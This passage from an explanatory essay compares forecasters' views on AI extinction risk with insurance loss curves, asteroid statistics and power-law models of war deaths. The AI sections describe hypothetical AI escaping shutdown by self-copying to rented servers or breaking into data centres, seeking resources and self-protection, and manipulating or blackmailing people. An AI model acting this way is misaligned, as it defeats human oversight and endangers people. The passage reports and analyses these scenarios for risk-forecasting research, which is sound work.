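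The shutdown condition can be read loosely or strictly. A model could perhaps satisfy it by renting servers from several cloud companies, so that new copies start whenever someone deletes an old one. A stricter evaluator might require the model to break into secured data centres and run there undetected, which is much harder, especially for large models that need specialised hardware. If the question resolved yes under the looser reading, that would be weaker evidence of danger than many participants had in mind when they gave their forecasts.

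Partial evidence should change people's forecasts before the question resolves. A sceptic who would forecast 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no should already forecast 0.55% if new evaluations persuade her that the two answers are equally likely. On the same evidence, Yael should go from 22.9% to about 25%. The sceptic's forecast would be more than five times as high as before, yet the gap between her and Yael would be wider in percentage points. For pairs like Blake and Yael, too, forecasts would converge only if the answer is no, so evidence that makes a yes more likely also makes convergence less likely.

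### What did separate the groups

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

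Sceptics gave several reasons for this delay. A few important tasks may still need people long after AI can do the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI system with little physical reach would find it hard to take control of resources. Companies or governments might also develop powerful AI and then hardly use it. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Many of the concerned thought that human-level AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world by paying, tricking or blackmailing people.

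The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The organisers added a lower rung to the severity ladder by asking whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Sceptics thought this about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's forecasts for the two were fairly close. Sceptics argued that some people live in remote places and would take time to find. The concerned group replied that an AI system dangerous enough to kill most people would probably go on to kill the rest, either because they posed a threat or as a side effect of using the planet's resources. The groups' medians still differed by a factor of 32 on the lower rung, so their views on whether anyone would survive explain only part of their disagreement.

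They also disagreed about whether advanced AI would have goals that gave it reason to kill people. The median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned. The medians for people using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.03% and 0.5%. Sceptics argued that few of the goals an AI system could have would require human extinction. The concerned argued that many goals would lead to it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

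Sceptics also expected AI systems to cause visible trouble before they became unstoppable, and expected people to respond by shutting them down or tightening the rules. The concerned group thought competition would push companies and governments to take risks.

The groups' deeper disagreement was about arguments with many steps. A sceptic might list five things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out and give each a 50% chance, which makes extinction about 3% likely. A concerned forecaster might list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each the same 50% chance, which makes extinction 97% likely. Both calculations are valid, so the result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was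 the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would soon vanish, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Subtracting each group's median probability that none of these would happen from 100% leaves 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, though the two groups differed greatly on timing.

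| Period of the bad outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to 39.6%, well above 30%, which can happen when medians come from different people. It isn't clear from these numbers which group was more pessimistic overall, but their positions clearly cross over around 2100. If we treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts, a sceptic who reached 2100 without any of these outcomes would still put the chance of a later one at roughly 35%, while a concerned forecaster would put it at about 6%.

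The groups may also have had different disasters in mind. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned group put far more of its probability on extinction. Because the category includes such different outcomes, the groups' similar totals are weak evidence that they agree about extinction.

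### When peers change their minds

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would, in 2030, put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%, a large increase but at most a fifth of their peers' median.

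The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own forecast of the risk to 6% if it happened. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not change their forecasts. This made it the most divisive question in the study. It was expected to increase disagreement in its median pair by about 10%, mainly because the researchers would probably not change their minds, which would make the concerned person more worried.

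Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence, assuming that people they trust would change their minds only after learning something important. That reasoning is sound enough, but it makes peers' opinions an awkward indicator. If the superforecasters become more worried by 2030, anyone deciding whether to follow them will need to know what persuaded them, and that event would probably have made a better question. The indicator could also reinforce itself if some superforecasters became more worried because others had.

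### Why the indicators separated them so little

The project may have missed better questions. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and wording mattered a great deal. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Yet asking whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. The organisers also never asked about combinations of events. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1% after a yes on the METR question and to 1.3% after two growing AI disasters, but might go much higher after both.

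Another explanation is that the important evidence will arrive after 2030. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1% or higher by then, so sceptics must consider large upward movements unlikely. The concerned group could coherently expect to move much further. Someone at 25%, for example, could expect a 75% chance of falling to 5% by 2030 and a 25% chance of rising to 85%. But for the median concerned participant, even the most informative question removed only about 5% of the uncertainty, so this group did not expect to learn very much over the next seven years.

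Waiting longer may not resolve the disagreement, however. The project included one question with a later deadline, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The groups disagreed strongly, with medians of 2% and 43% and no overlap between their ranges. It was also the most informative question for the concerned group. Yet for the median pair it was expected to increase disagreement by about 5%, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI had arrived. This is only one question, and it concerns economic growth, so a question about dangerous behaviour with a similarly late deadline might do better.

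The disagreement may also come from people's general outlook, such as how much they trust theory or how quickly they expect the world to change. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In those terms, an answer to the METR question could settle the factual premise that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but not the causal premise that such systems would destroy humanity. People would still have to judge the causal premise by the kinds of argument they already trust or distrust.

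The groups' reluctance to learn from each other's experts fits this explanation. The split over economic growth fits it less well, because both groups were divided. Of the 11 concerned participants, five thought rapid growth would be a bad sign and six thought it would be a good one. People who otherwise share an outlook therefore sometimes disagree about what an indicator means, and a study that compares only the two groups will miss that disagreement.

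## Loss curves in catastrophe insurance

Insurers have to price disasters larger than any they have paid for. They do this by estimating a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the chance of a loss at least that large. The rungs of a severity ladder are points on the same kind of curve, but insurers can compare the part of their curve for smaller losses with real claims.

Until the early 1990s, most insurers relied on their own records. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses*, the most common method was to calculate the ratio of catastrophe losses to ordinary losses over a long period and apply it to expected future ordinary losses. This method fails when the record is shorter than the usual gap between the worst disasters. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) gives the example of Texas, where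 150 years of records include no Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, so an insurer with only those records would charge nothing for that risk.

### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model adds a large set of imaginary events to the historical record. The *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, describes how these models work.

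Modellers first simulate thousands of storms based on hurricane physics and the historical record. Each storm has a path, a wind speed at every place it crosses, and an annual rate, the average number of such storms expected per year. A rate of 0.001 means once in 1,000 years.

The insurer then supplies the location, value and construction of every building it covers. A damage function uses the wind speed at each building, along with details such as the age of the roof, to estimate the share of the building's value that the storm would probably destroy. Finally, the model applies each policy's terms to calculate how much of the damage the insurer must pay for.

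The American Academy of Actuaries uses an example home in Florida with $373,500 of cover, including contents and temporary living costs. If a simulated storm hits it with winds of 130 miles per hour, and the damage function gives a 20% loss at that speed, the damage comes to $74,700. The owner pays the first 2% of the insured value, or $7,470, and the insurer pays the other $67,230. The insurer's total loss from the storm is the sum of these payments for every building it insures in the storm's path.

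### Reading the curve

After repeating this for every storm, the insurer has a list of events, each with a rate and a loss. Here is a made-up list of three events, with losses in millions of dollars.

| Annual rate | Loss | Chance in a year of a single event at least this costly | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 3.05% | 33 years |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.09% | 91 years |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.10% | 1,000 years |

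To find the chance in the third column, add the rates of all events that are at least that costly. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give a formula for events that happen independently at a constant average rate, which here becomes

chance of at least one such event in a year = 1 − e^(−total rate).

For a loss of 10 or more, the total rate is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.031, which gives an annual chance of 3.05%. The return period is one divided by that chance.

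The third column shows the occurrence exceedance curve, which gives the chance that the year's largest single event costs at least a given amount. The aggregate exceedance curve gives the chance that all the year's events together cost at least that amount. In the example, the chance of a single loss of 60 or more is 0.10%, because only the largest event costs that much. The chance that the year's losses total 60 or more is 0.12%, because the two smaller events could also reach that total if they happened in the same year.

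The average annual loss is the sum of each rate times its loss:

0.02 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 + 0.001 × 500 = 1.2.

The rarest event contributes 0.5 to the average annual loss, more than 40% of the total, although there is a 90% chance that it will not happen in the next 100 years. If its true rate were 0.003 per year, the average annual loss would be 2.2. But the rarest events do not always contribute the most. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) works through an example with five categories of hurricane, in which Category 2 storms contribute twice as much to the average as Category 5 storms.

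The NAIC primer describes a return period as an average likelihood, "not a schedule", but people easily mistake it for a forecast of timing. An event with a 1,000-year return period has about a 0.1% chance of happening next year, a 9.5% chance of happening within a century and a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 years. The chance for next year is still 0.1% whether the event happened last year or has not happened for 2,000 years.

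Insurers pass part of the risk of very large losses to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. The American Academy of Actuaries models 100,000 Florida homes for which the 100-year hurricane loss is $1,315 million and the 250-year loss is $1,902 million. A reinsurer that covers losses between these two amounts would pay about $3.4 million a year on average, but the standard deviation of its yearly payment is 11.6 times that average. For losses between the 250-year and 500-year levels, the average payment is only $1.3 million a year, and the standard deviation is 17.7 times the average. Price negotiations often start with the average plus some multiple of the standard deviation, so cover for rarer disasters usually costs more per dollar of expected loss.

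### What claims can and cannot check

Insurers can check the lower part of the curve against claims. If a model predicts a $10 million loss about every five years and the insurer has had ten in the last 20 years, the model is probably wrong. No insurer has enough data to check a 1,000-year loss this way.

Suppose a rival model of the three-event example uses a rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 for the largest event. The chance of a loss of at least 10 falls only from 3.05% to 2.97%, a difference too small to detect in any claims record. But the average annual loss falls from 1.2 to 0.75.

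Insurers rely on physics and comparisons between models for the upper part of the curve. Sea temperature limits how strong a hurricane can become, and the length of a fault limits the size of an earthquake. In Florida, a state commission has independent experts review hurricane models, and insurers may base their rates only on models it accepts. The state's hurricane fund used a weighted average of five models, according to Homer and Li. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers learn from much of the same research and the same few severe storms.

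Different models can also give very different results. The American Academy of Actuaries lists this range among the models' limitations, but argues that other methods are probably even more uncertain. *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty* (2011), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, adds that poor data on the insured buildings and badly chosen settings cause errors beyond those in the model itself.

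### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992. Within hours, Applied Insurance Research, a modelling firm that Karen Clark had founded five years earlier, estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. According to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), the industry's own early projections were in the mid-single-digit billions. A person quoted in Insurance & Technology recalled that people had somehow come to think of $7 billion as the maximum. The final figure was about $15.5 billion. Nine insurers became insolvent according to the American Academy of Actuaries, or 11 according to a modeller quoted in Insurance & Technology.

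The firm's estimate was a striking success, but it tested only part of the model. The storm had already happened, so the modellers needed to know what stood in its path and how much damage the wind would do, but not how often such storms happen. An estimate of $13 billion could be just as accurate whether Andrew was a 30-year or a 300-year event. Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm "was not the 'Big One'" and should not have surprised anyone, but the size of the loss alone could not prove her right.

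### A revision that changed the tail

In 2011, the modelling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS) released version 11 of its American hurricane model. The new version raised the estimate of the industry's 100-year loss by about 50%, according to Intelligent Insurer's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011). It also doubled, on average, the expected losses of insurance-linked securities, which are investments that lose money when a specified disaster happens.

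A presentation by Liberty Mutual Reinsurance (2012) describes the same change in two ways. The loss with a 1% annual chance rose by 50%, while the annual chance of the old 1-in-100 loss rose by 150%. Insurers had expected a loss of that older size once in 100 years on average and now expected it once in 40, although no hurricane had caused the change.

The effect varied between portfolios, and estimates by the insurance broker Marsh ranged from a 50% fall to a 300% rise, according to Leader's Edge (2011). Insurance Journal (2011) reported that expected losses rose by only 6.5% across Florida, and that wind risk fell in some coastal areas, including Miami-Dade. In Louisiana, the average annual loss from wind rose by 50%. According to minutes from LPCIC (2011), RMS told the state's insurer of last resort that the main reason was a new method for estimating how storms weaken after they reach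 land.

RMS had checked the new version against reconstructed losses from more than 20 hurricanes since 1985, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011). That is a good test of the damage estimates, but 26 years of losses are weak evidence about the 1-in-100 loss. The chance of not seeing such a loss in 26 years is 77% if its annual chance is 1%, the old estimate, and 52% if its annual chance is 2.5%, the new one. Even 26 years without such a loss would therefore favour the old estimate by only about three to two.

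### Asteroids

Asteroid impacts are the best case for a loss curve that extends to human extinction, because astronomers can count the asteroids before any of them hits. They can also estimate how many they have missed. If 95% of the large asteroids that a new survey detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. Craters on the Moon and the flashes of small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere also help check estimates of how often impacts happen.

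The energy of an impact depends on the asteroid's mass and speed, and the mass rises with the cube of the diameter. The energies below assume a stony asteroid moving at 20 km per second, and the intervals are rough averages.

| Diameter | Energy in megatons of TNT | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 | 1,000 years |
| 140 m | 200 | 20,000 years |
| 1 km | 75,000 | 500,000 years |
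| 10 km | 75 million | 100 million years |

On these averages, the chance that an asteroid at least 1 km across will hit Earth in the next 100 years is about one in 5,000. But astronomers have found roughly 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of this size and know of none that will hit in that time. The undiscovered 5% leave a chance of about one in 100,000, not counting comets. The search has lowered the estimate without anyone having to wait for an impact. By contrast, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would hardly change their long-run forecasts after several years without an AI catastrophe.

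The tournament's median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 at 0.0043%. Even if an impact by any undiscovered asteroid at least 1 km wide were certain to kill everyone, asteroids would account for less than a quarter of that figure. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as comets or volcanoes, or from people's difficulty with very small probabilities. A curve based on counted objects makes such a check possible.

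The number of people an impact would kill is less certain. A 1 km asteroid could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, but the death toll would depend on food stocks, trade and how governments responded. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about 10 km across and wiped out roughly three quarters of species. This is good evidence that such an impact is terrible for large animals, but humans can store grain and grow food under artificial light, which those animals could not. Counting and physics support the whole ladder of impact sizes, but the probability that mass death leads to extinction still depends on climate models and judgement.

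### What a curve for extinction would borrow

A curve for extinction would give the chance that a disaster kills at least any given share of humanity, up to 100%. The curve can never rise as the death toll grows, so the probability it gives for extinction could not exceed the one it gives for a global catastrophe. It would also give every step probability, which is the chance that a disaster reaching one level of severity also reaches the next. In the three-event table, the rate of losses of at least 50 is 0.011 and the rate of losses of at least 500 is 0.001, so a loss that reaches 50 has about a 9% chance of reaching 500.

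Annual rates would let people convert a forecast to any deadline, although the rates would have to change over time. The superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe, if treated as one person's forecasts, imply an annual chance of about 0.001% before 2030 and 0.03% between 2050 and 2100. Insurers can mostly avoid this problem because they usually sell cover one year at a time and can update their model before the next sale.

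Forecasters could also state uncertainty separately for each size of loss, as catastrophe insurers do. The range for the probability of a global catastrophe might run from half to double the central estimate, while the range for extinction might span a factor of 100. If forecasters give only a median for each, the two estimates look equally reliable.

Combining curves would require care, because the two common methods Homer and Li describe give different results. One averages the chances at each size of loss, and the other averages the sizes of loss at each return period. In one of their examples, the largest possible loss is 500 in one model and 272 in the other. Averaging the sizes makes the largest loss 386, while averaging the chances keeps a loss of 500 possible. Suppose one forecaster thinks the 10,000-year disaster would kill everyone and another thinks it would kill 2% of humanity.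 Averaging the sizes gives 51%, which neither of them predicted, and the combined curve no longer shows extinction at that return period.

A curve for extinction would lack most of what makes an insurer's curve credible. For most causes, there are no objects to count and no accepted damage function. Researchers can fit curves to the deaths in past wars and pandemics, but they must assume that the pattern continues far beyond the largest event on record. Insurers also have money at stake and can learn from a disaster that ruins some of their competitors, whereas nobody could correct an extinction curve after an extinction.

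### Loss curves for AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method and applies it to cyberattacks that use AI. The researchers choose plausible scenarios, divide each into measurable stages between an AI capability and real harm, and estimate numbers for each stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes one intended result as the probability that a system exceeds a certain level of harm within a set time. This would be one point on an exceedance curve, and repeating the calculation for other levels of harm would trace the rest. However, errors in the estimates for separate stages multiply, as they do on a severity ladder.

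*Dark Speculation* (2025) instead models how often harmful AI events happen and how large the resulting losses are. Its simplest version gives the losses an exponential distribution, in which very large losses are extremely rare. The paper stresses that researchers must first be able to specify the distribution of losses given an event, and this choice has a large effect. The table compares an exponential distribution with the Pareto distribution that *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* uses in its simulations, both adjusted to an average loss of $1 billion.

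| Loss from one event | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 37% | 30% |
| At least $10 billion | 0.0045% | 0.46% |
| At least $100 billion | practically zero | 0.00075% |

No one has records of even a few dozen AI disasters, and a researcher who did might still struggle to tell which distribution was right, although the distributions differ by a factor of 100 at $10 billion. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that modellers estimating how AI failures could affect many customers at once can only use analogies, such as cloud outages and attacks on widely used software.

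Existing data on AI incidents are a poor substitute for records of insured losses. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2% in four databases of incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his caution that these figures also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and are not estimates of insured losses. Claims are still small. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial thinks known cases could easily cost the industry about $100 million, but AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses. Allianz warns that insurers may record some AI losses under other headings, such as cyber insurance.

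Shared systems make the upper part of the curve particularly hard to estimate. An insurer can predict the total cost of thousands of house fires in different cities fairly well because the fires are largely independent, but thousands of companies that rely on the same AI model could all suffer losses on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a limit on the maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. These studies help insurers identify which losses might happen together, but an exceedance curve would also need a rate and a size for each combination.

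Insurers may never have much commercial reason to extend an AI loss curve as far as extinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but considers much larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable. Governments might pay for models of those disasters, as Florida does for hurricanes, but they would have little claims data to check the models against.

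## Extrapolating from the death tolls of wars

Insurers simulate storms because their claims records are too short to include the worst ones. Researchers who study war have two centuries of fairly reliable death tolls, and some have fitted a curve to them and extended it to a war that kills everyone.

### Richardson's pattern

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and made two claims about them. He thought that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, and that their death tolls follow a power law, in which the frequency of wars falls as a fixed power of their size:

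frequency of wars with x deaths ∝ x^(−α), for all x above some minimum.

The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail, with more very large wars. Under this law, the chance that a war with at least a deaths also reaches b deaths is

(a/b)^(α − 1).

On a severity ladder this is a step probability, and it depends only on the ratio between the two rungs. If α is 1.5, 32% of the wars that kill 10,000 people also kill 100,000, and 32% of those that kill 10 million also kill 100 million. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that this pattern implies rare catastrophic wars do not differ statistically from common smaller ones. If this held all the way up the ladder, we could use the smaller wars to work out the step probabilities that nobody has observed.

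Few everyday quantities follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes an imaginary country where heights do, but with the same average as American heights today. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people in random order would see a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist.

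Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, had tested Richardson's claims a year earlier in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The largest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, excluding civilians.

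For n wars above a minimum size m, the standard estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(x/m) over those wars).

Clauset's method also sets the minimum at the point above which a power law fits best, which was 7,061 battle deaths. That left 51 wars, and the exponent fitted to them was 1.53 ± 0.07. He then generated artificial sets of wars from this power law, and 78% of them fitted it worse than the real wars did, so the data give no reason to reject it.

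Because the formula uses logarithms, a single war, however large, has little influence on the exponent. Another war the size of the Second World War would lower the estimate from 1.53 to about 1.50.

It also takes a long peace to show that the risk of large wars has fallen. Clauset counts a war as large if it has at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet when he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars stay as rare as they have been since then, it will take about another century to show that the improvement is more than luck. A blog post from the University of Oslo reaches partly different conclusions from the same data on battle deaths.

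If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any 100 years is 43%. Clauset also calculated the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, the median wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that it is less than 400 years and a 95% chance that it is less than 11,000.

Clauset told the magazine that nobody should treat these numbers as predictions. He uses them to test whether wars could have followed the same pattern throughout history. Since the expected wait is shorter than recorded history and no such war has happened, he concludes that the pattern must have changed before the last 200 years. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Earth had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. It still shows that a pattern seen over two centuries may not hold over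 two thousand years.

### From the Second World War to everyone

A war that killed eight billion people would be about 480 times as large as the Second World War, measured in battle deaths. The table shows, for different exponents, the chance that a war at least as large as the Second World War would kill eight billion people.

| Tail exponent | Chance of reaching 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1 in 9 |
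| 1.46 | 1 in 17 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 22 |
| 1.53 | 1 in 26 |
| 1.60 | 1 in 41 |
| 1.74 | 1 in 97 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 |

Clauset's margin of error runs from 1.46 to 1.60, which changes the answer by a factor of about 2.4. The disagreement between researchers is larger. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, in their essay *How bad could a war get?*, report exponents from 1.35 to 1.74 in six papers and a book, which changes the answer elevenfold.

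In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the chance that any given war reaches eight billion battle deaths at 3 in 10,000. Clauset's figures give almost the same probability. About 54% of the wars in his data exceed 7,061 deaths. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.53, 1.6% of those would be at least as large as the Second World War, and one in 26 of these would reach eight billion deaths. Multiplying the three fractions gives 3.3 in 10,000.

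The choice of what to count also matters. By one common estimate, the Second World War killed 73 million people in all, including civilians, or about 3% of humanity. Eight billion is only 110 times 73 million, and 100% is only 32 times 3%. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance that a war of that size kills everyone is therefore one in 22 if we count battle deaths, one in 10 if we count all deaths, and one in 6 if we count the share of humanity killed. (The exponent itself may also change with the unit.)

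Clauset prefers to count war deaths in absolute numbers. He argues that dividing deaths by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. That is a good reason not to use shares when studying what causes wars. But a forecast of extinction is about the share of the population that dies, so anyone who works in absolute numbers eventually has to compare the death toll with world population.

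### A ceiling at the size of humanity

A power law has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to wars that kill 80 billion people. If the exponent is 2 or lower, as it is in all these studies, the average death toll is infinite. The average across recorded wars then never settles on a fixed value, because a war large enough to push it up again eventually occurs.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way to keep the heavy tail but add the ceiling. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths of soldiers and civilians, and rescaled them to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. They then stretched the scale so that the ceiling moved to infinity. If H is the world population, L the smallest conflict they consider and Y the death toll, the stretched value is

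Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

For any war in the historical record, Z is close to the real death toll, but it grows rapidly as Y approaches H:

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths (Y) | Stretched value (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 19% | 1.37 billion | 1.52 billion |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 99% | 7.13 billion | 33 billion |
| 100% | 7.2 billion | infinite |

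Since Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit an ordinary heavy-tailed curve to it. They used the generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that includes power laws as well as curves with thinner tails or a fixed maximum. Above a high enough threshold, some member of the family fits the tail of most kinds of data well. Their fit corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.63, a little higher than Clauset's. They then converted the curve back to real deaths and calculated the average, which is finite because of the ceiling.

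For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths in 2015 terms, the true average was 36.9 million deaths, compared with 17.7 million for the conflicts on record. Across different thresholds and versions of the data, the true average was always at least 1.5 times the recorded one. The recorded average is too low because the largest conflicts that could happen are so rare that even 2,000 years of history probably don't include them.

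Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think the truth could be a tenth of the usual figure of 13 million. They therefore repeated the analysis 100,000 times with up to 10% of the larger conflicts removed at random. In more than 99% of cases, the tail stayed heavy enough to suggest an infinite average, so errors in individual death tolls evidently matter little. But the test provides no evidence about conflicts larger than any on their list. The deadliest, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity between 184 and 280, by their dating. Spread evenly over those years, the deaths come to about 1% of humanity every five years, far short of the 10% that defines a global catastrophe.

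Cirillo and Taleb used their curve to estimate the average, but we can also use it to estimate the last step of a severity ladder. It implies that a conflict which kills 10% of humanity has a 4.6% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors. A power law with the same exponent and no ceiling gives a 24% chance of going from 10% to 100%. The ceiling therefore makes extinction about five times less likely, but that factor depends on how Cirillo and Taleb chose to stretch the scale. Another formula could fit all 565 conflicts equally well and give a very different answer near the ceiling.

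### Two estimates that differ by a factor of two billion

Before his essay with Martin, Clare used Braumoeller's figure to estimate the chance that a war will cause human extinction by 2100. One war every two years would mean about 38 wars, and with a 0.03% chance for each, the total risk is a little over 1%. Clare lowered this to 0.95%, or 0.0124% a year, to allow for the possibility that war has become less dangerous since 1945. In the later essay, he and Martin examined whether a power law was justified. They found that few studies had compared it with other curves, and that some other curves fitted the same wars about equally well. They also found no firm reason to think that a war could not kill everyone.

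Vasco Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, replied that the risk is 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion. This is roughly two billion times lower than Clare's figure, although both used the Correlates of War data. Grilo looked at the share of humanity killed each year rather than the deaths in each war, and assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. He fitted 111 types of curve, every type in a standard software library, to the deadliest 10% of years from 1816 to 2014. His estimate is the median result from the 100 curves that fitted best.

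Clare objected to treating years as separate observations, since one bad year of war often follows another. This is a serious problem for the sample size, because 12 of Grilo's 20 or so worst years come from the two world wars. Grilo used years because births continue during a war. A war that killed eight billion people over a century would not end humanity if enough children were born in the meantime, and world population grew during both world wars.

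The gap comes from the type of curve, not from this choice. When Grilo fitted a power law to his annual data, he got an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. Most of the other curves fall much faster beyond the worst year on record. In that year, combatant deaths alone came to 0.15% of humanity, so every curve has to extrapolate far beyond the data to reach extinction. Of the 111 types of curve, 102 fitted the logarithms of the death shares almost perfectly, but their estimates of the annual chance of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%.

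Clauset commented on a draft and concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science." He said that the measure of fit Grilo used is not a good guide for heavy-tailed data. He also warned that because the largest events are so rare, their frequency often seems to fall faster than a power law when it doesn't.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) repeated the exercise with the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. The table compares the two studies' estimates of the annual probability of extinction.

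| Curve | 1816–2014 | 1400–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% | practically zero |
| Generalised Pareto | zero | 0.035% |
| Median of the curves | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ | practically zero |

Switching to the second dataset reversed which curve, the power law or the generalised Pareto, implied the higher risk of extinction. Grilo considers the generalised Pareto a poor fit to that dataset, despite its slightly better score. But if changing the dataset can reverse the results, neither deserves much confidence.

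He therefore relied more on fitting power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The annual risk was close to Clare's 0.0124% when he used about half of all the years, but fell to about 9 × 10⁻¹² when he used only the 32 worst. Grilo prefers the second result because those years are closest to extinction. However, the very worst years fell during the Thirty Years' War, in the first half of the seventeenth century, and the catalogue is so incomplete for this period that he multiplied the recorded deaths by about 12. This correction rests on what the catalogue's creator, Peter Brecke, called not much better than a wild guess. Without it, the worst years would be those of the world wars. The sharp fall at the end of the tail may therefore reflect the details of the Thirty Years' War and the guess behind the correction.

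### Averaging curves that disagree

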